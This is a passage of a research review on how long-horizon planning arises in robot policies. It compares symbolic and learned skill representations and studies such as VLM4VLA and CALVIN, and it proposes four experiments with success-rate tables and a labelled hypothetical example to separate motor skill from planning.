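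Most benchmarks can't separate the rival accounts. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 benchmarks, including 31 for robotic systems. Twenty-nine of those 31 score the robot's actions directly, but none directly scores its planning, for example by checking the order of its subgoals. Another survey, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), recommends measuring planning separately from differences in motor policies, observations, tools and computing budgets. It suggests counting impossible actions, subgoals in the wrong order and dead ends. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) similarly recommends giving every system the same means of carrying out its decisions. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and a learned policy on BEHAVIOR falls well short of this standard.

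### Nearly the same skills, different planners

Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* by keeping a simulated robot arm's skills nearly constant while changing how its planner represented those skills.

The arm rearranges six blocks on a table. It can move a block to a free spot, stack it on another block or take it off a tower, but only if nothing is on top of it. The team made 100 tasks for each length from 1 to 14 skills, where the length is the smallest number of skills that solves the task. On each turn:

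1. The planner proposes sequences of skills.
2. A world model predicts the scene after each skill.
3. The planner picks the sequence whose predicted scenes come closest to the goal.
4. A motor policy carries out only the first skill, as a series of 256 commands. The robot then observes the real scene and plans again.

The robot gets five more turns than the task's minimum, so it can correct some mistakes.

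The most informative representation was a symbolic label, such as "stack block A on block B", with hand-written rules for when each skill is possible and what it changes. An object-centric code records which object moves and where it goes. A network learns these codes from the scenes before and after each demonstrated skill. A simpler learned code represents a change in the scene without identifying the object. The least informative was a compressed version of the random numbers that the policy turns into a movement. In the baseline, a planner chose individual gripper commands, about 38 per skill.

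| What the planner chooses | How often the policy carries out the choice | Success on one-skill tasks | Success on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic label | 98% | 93–96% | 93–96% up to six skills, then falling |
| Object-centric code | 92% | 92% | half to three quarters of the label's rate at two to five skills |
| Learned code | 90% | 79% | 5% at six skills |
| Compressed random numbers | 30% (any valid skill) | 8% | 0% |
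| Single control actions | not applicable | 1% | 0% |

Each representation needed its own policy, so the skills weren't identical. But all the policies learned from the same demonstrations with the same type of network, and those using labels or codes were about equally reliable.

The last row shows how much the unit of planning matters. Moving one block is a single decision for a planner that chooses skills, but a long-horizon problem for one that chooses gripper commands. The gripper-command planner succeeded in 9% of moves under 10 centimetres and in none of the longer ones.

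### Why 5% and not 24%?

The robot using learned codes completed 79% of one-skill tasks but only 5% of six-skill tasks. If it had a 79% chance of completing each skill, independently of the others, it would complete six in a row 0.79⁶ ≈ 24% of the time. Planning may not explain the whole gap between 24% and 5%, because the six-skill tasks also left less room for retries. The robot had six turns to complete one skill but only eleven to complete six, which is less than one spare turn per skill.

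The success rate can also be higher than the formula predicts. With symbolic labels, the robot solved at least 93% of six-skill tasks, while the formula gives 0.98⁶, or 89%. This is presumably because the robot could use its spare turns to correct mistakes.

A better comparison uses the policy's 90% success rate at carrying out the code it receives. At that rate, the robot would complete six skills in a row 53% of the time, even without retries. Poor execution therefore explains only part of the drop to 5%, unless skills become much less reliable in the scenes that arise during long tasks. The rest probably comes from choosing the wrong skills. In a separate test of identifying which action had led to an observed result, the world model ranked the right action first 98% of the time with labels and 60% with learned codes.

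Most of the labels' advantage on short tasks came from the hand-written rules. When Matoses Gimenez and colleagues removed the rules, the success rate with labels fell by 10 to 47 percentage points, nearly to the level of the codes. But the rules alone weren't enough. A robot that chose valid skills at random, without predicting their results, solved no tasks of any length.

On tasks of seven or more skills, success fell even with labels, because the search missed good plans. In one 14-skill task, the world model correctly rated the best plan far above random sequences, but the search often didn't reach that plan. The planner discards partial plans that don't bring the scene closer to the goal, so it can discard those that start by moving blocks out of the way, which rebuilding a tower sometimes requires. Keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 didn't help. On another 14-skill task, where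 the preparatory moves soon reduced the predicted distance to the goal, the robot succeeded in 87% of trials.

At about the same level of motor skill, success on six-skill tasks ranged from 5% to more than 93%. This is strong evidence that reliable skills aren't enough for long tasks. It also fits the view that planning needs a separate mechanism, although here people wrote the rules and no language model was involved. But the result doesn't rule out the incremental account, because the team didn't vary the amount of motor training. The object-centric code even gives that account some support, since the robot learned a fairly useful basis for planning from examples of movement, though people had first divided those examples into skills and given the robot a list of objects.

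### Four tests and what each account predicts

Separating the accounts requires changing one possible source of planning at a time and following the results through training. Four experiments could do this.

| Experiment | Incremental account | Discontinuous account | Separate-source account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase motor training and score plans with a perfect controller | Plans improve steadily | Plans stay poor, then improve sharply | Plans don't improve |
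| Train matched models with and without language data | Models with equal motor skill do equally well on long tasks | No difference, unless language supplies the missing mechanism | The model with language data does better on long tasks, even with equal motor skill |
| Measure success by task length throughout training | Planning rises smoothly as skills improve | Planning jumps while skills improve smoothly | Planning follows the language data, whatever the skills do |
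| Look for internal plans throughout training and disable them | Plans get longer as control improves | Plans that affect behaviour appear abruptly | Plans come with language training, and motor training doesn't lengthen them |

The separate-source account is only about the cause of planning, and the entries in its column assume that the cause is language data.

### Vary the motor training

Researchers could train copies of one network on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of robot control, then test each copy's planning in a simulator. The copy would only choose the next skill, and the simulator would carry out every valid choice perfectly. The test chores, such as carrying a bowl and a popcorn bag to a closed microwave, would require an order of steps that no demonstration contains. Each copy's score would be the number of useful choices it makes before its first mistake.

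*ESI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, also leaves out low-level control, so that a slipped grasp isn't mistaken for bad reasoning. But a perfect controller removes the need to avoid skills the robot performs badly, which is part of good planning.

The main confound is forgetting. Aissi and colleagues found that robot training can leave a model almost unable to answer questions, so a copy might know what to do next but be unable to name it. Researchers could give every copy the same brief training in naming skills, then check that each copy can name the right skill when a task needs only one. A copy that fails this check shouldn't count as a bad planner.

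The experiments would also have to measure each copy's motor skill instead of assuming that it grows with the amount of data. *StarVLA-α* (2026) found that extra robot pretraining helped a strong vision-language model when the data closely matched the final task, but could make it worse otherwise.

Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) scored plans in a similar way in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*. They tested 15 vision-language models in simulated homes and, for the planning test, gave the models functions to call for movement. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 67% of the planning tasks and 28% of the navigation tasks, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 38% and 61%. One model can therefore be better than another at planning but worse at navigation, though these models differ in many ways besides their motor training.

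The team also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities with perfect versions, one at a time. On tasks that required exploring a room or moving objects, the model did better when given either a ready-made plan or the ability to teleport to objects in view. A perfect description of the scene hardly helped. Researchers could make the same substitutions for a robot policy at each stage of its training to see whether planning becomes less of an obstacle as control improves.

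Other work compares kinds of training but not amounts. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) scored reasoning separately from action. It found that training only on actions caused forgetting and that adding questions about robot scenes prevented it. The model in *SWAM* (2026), trained on about 47,000 hours of robot and human experience, beat several VLAs at controlling robots in new conditions, but the paper reports that the model offers limited support for planning in several stages. This hints that control can improve without much planning, though the paper gives no separate planning score.

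### Remove the language data

A fair test of language's effect would compare two networks with the same design, robot data and amount of training, only one of which learns from text. Both would attempt long tasks at a point in training when they perform single skills equally well.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the simplest version of this comparison in *VLM4VLA*. They trained the same networks on robot data twice, once starting from a pretrained vision-language model and once from random weights. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five table-top tasks in a row, the pretrained version of one model completed 3.86 tasks on average, while the version that started from random weights completed 1.38.

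Weaker basic skill could explain this result without any difference in planning, so the support for the separate-source account is not as strong as it looks. If a robot has the same chance of completing each task and stops at its first failure, an average of 1.38 completed tasks implies a success rate of about 60% per task, compared with about 92% for the pretrained version. Without pretraining, success also fell from 48% to 16% on a set of single tasks, such as picking up a spoon. Chen and Yang's survey lists CALVIN among the benchmarks that don't evaluate planning.

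Starting from random weights also removes what the model learned from images, and poor vision would hurt both individual skills and long-horizon planning. A third network, pretrained on images without any text, would separate the effect of losing language pretraining from the effect of losing visual pretraining. Developers would probably have to train it longer on robot data before its individual skills matched those of the language-trained network.

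Another approach is to keep the pretrained network and change only the additional data. The results so far are mixed:

- In *UniWAM* (2026), adding questions about images to the robot data left average success almost unchanged, at 67.1% compared with 67.5%. The same questions did help when the training also included videos of people.
- *BagelVLA* (2026) reports better results at sweeping up rubbish, pouring fries and stacking cubes after pretraining on written plans and image prediction. The paper credits the written plans, but the comparison removed both kinds of pretraining together.
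- Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, compared 89 policies. Combining images and text with data from other kinds of robot helped policies adapt to new long tasks. Having a policy write out its reasoning before acting didn't improve its results in simulation.

These gains could come from recognising objects and instructions better, since none of the three comparisons matched the models on single skills first.

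Language and motor training may also improve planning only in combination. Researchers could test this by training four versions of a network, one for each pairing of little or much language training with little or much motor training. If extra motor training improved plans only in the versions with much language training, neither the incremental nor the separate-source account would be right in its simple form.

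### Follow every task length through training

Success on long tasks can jump because many skill success rates are multiplied together, so this experiment has to track the individual skills too. Researchers would save a copy of the policy at perhaps fifty points in training and test each copy on tasks of one, two, four, eight and sixteen skills. They would also measure each skill's success rate when it starts from the positions where the robot's own earlier skills leave it.

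Dividing success on a long task by the product of the skill success rates gives an estimate of q, the chance that the robot chooses a workable sequence. In this made-up example, the robot attempts tasks of eight skills and each attempt ends at the first failure:

| Success rate per skill | Product for eight skills | Success on the whole task | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 22% | 0.5 |
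| 95% | 66% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 92% | 46% | 0.5 |

Success on the task more than doubles, but the robot's choice of sequences doesn't improve. The incremental account predicts that q rises steadily down the table, while the discontinuous account predicts that it stays low and then jumps.

Researchers should end each attempt at the first failure, because second attempts can raise success above the product. They should also plot every training run separately, because an average can hide jumps that happen at different times. A continuous measure, such as the probability that the network gives to a workable next skill, would show whether a sudden change in q followed a gradual build-up.

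The CALVIN results from Zhang and colleagues give one point on such a curve. Their policy based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed the first task 93.5% of the time and all five 69.3%, close to the 71% (0.935⁵) expected if each task succeeded independently at the first task's rate. For the policy based on the smaller KosMos-2, the same calculation gives 52%, but it completed all five tasks only 41% of the time. Since CALVIN barely tests planning, that shortfall is more likely due to trouble moving from one task to the next than to bad plans. The team tested each model at several points in training, but its main results include only the best checkpoint.

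*SeedPolicy* (2026) instead varied the number of demonstrations, from 50 to 100 to 200. Performance improved most on medium and long tasks, while on one short task, turning a switch, it was already near its limit with 50. This could happen without any change in planning, because the same small gain in each skill makes a bigger difference to a longer task.

### Find the plan and disable it

In the most direct experiment, researchers would save copies of a policy as it learns and use a simple probe on each copy's internal activations to predict which skill the robot will use three or four skills later. They would then erase that information from the network. If the information is a plan, the robot should still open doors and grasp bags but start making choices that cause trouble later, such as filling both hands too soon.

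Erasing part of a network can do general damage, so the researchers would need to compare the erasure with random changes of the same size and confirm that single skills still work. If the policy learned by imitation, the probe might also be detecting a memorised routine, so they should check whether what it detects changes when a late step of the chore changes.

Sokoban researchers have already done much of this, but their agents had no motor skill to improve. The experiment needs repeating with an agent that must learn to control a body. A simulated ant that pushes boxes around a maze would be a reasonable start, because researchers could still divide the maze into squares and look for a plan there. They could also make the ant's legs easier or harder to control without changing the puzzle.

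Existing probes of future events in robot policies cover only the next second or two. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a test procedure that would suit longer plans. The procedure runs four robot models with their original instructions, with a noun replaced, and with a random sentence, while keeping everything else, including the simulated scenes, the same. A planning test could change only the part of the instruction about the last step, then check whether the robot's first movements change.
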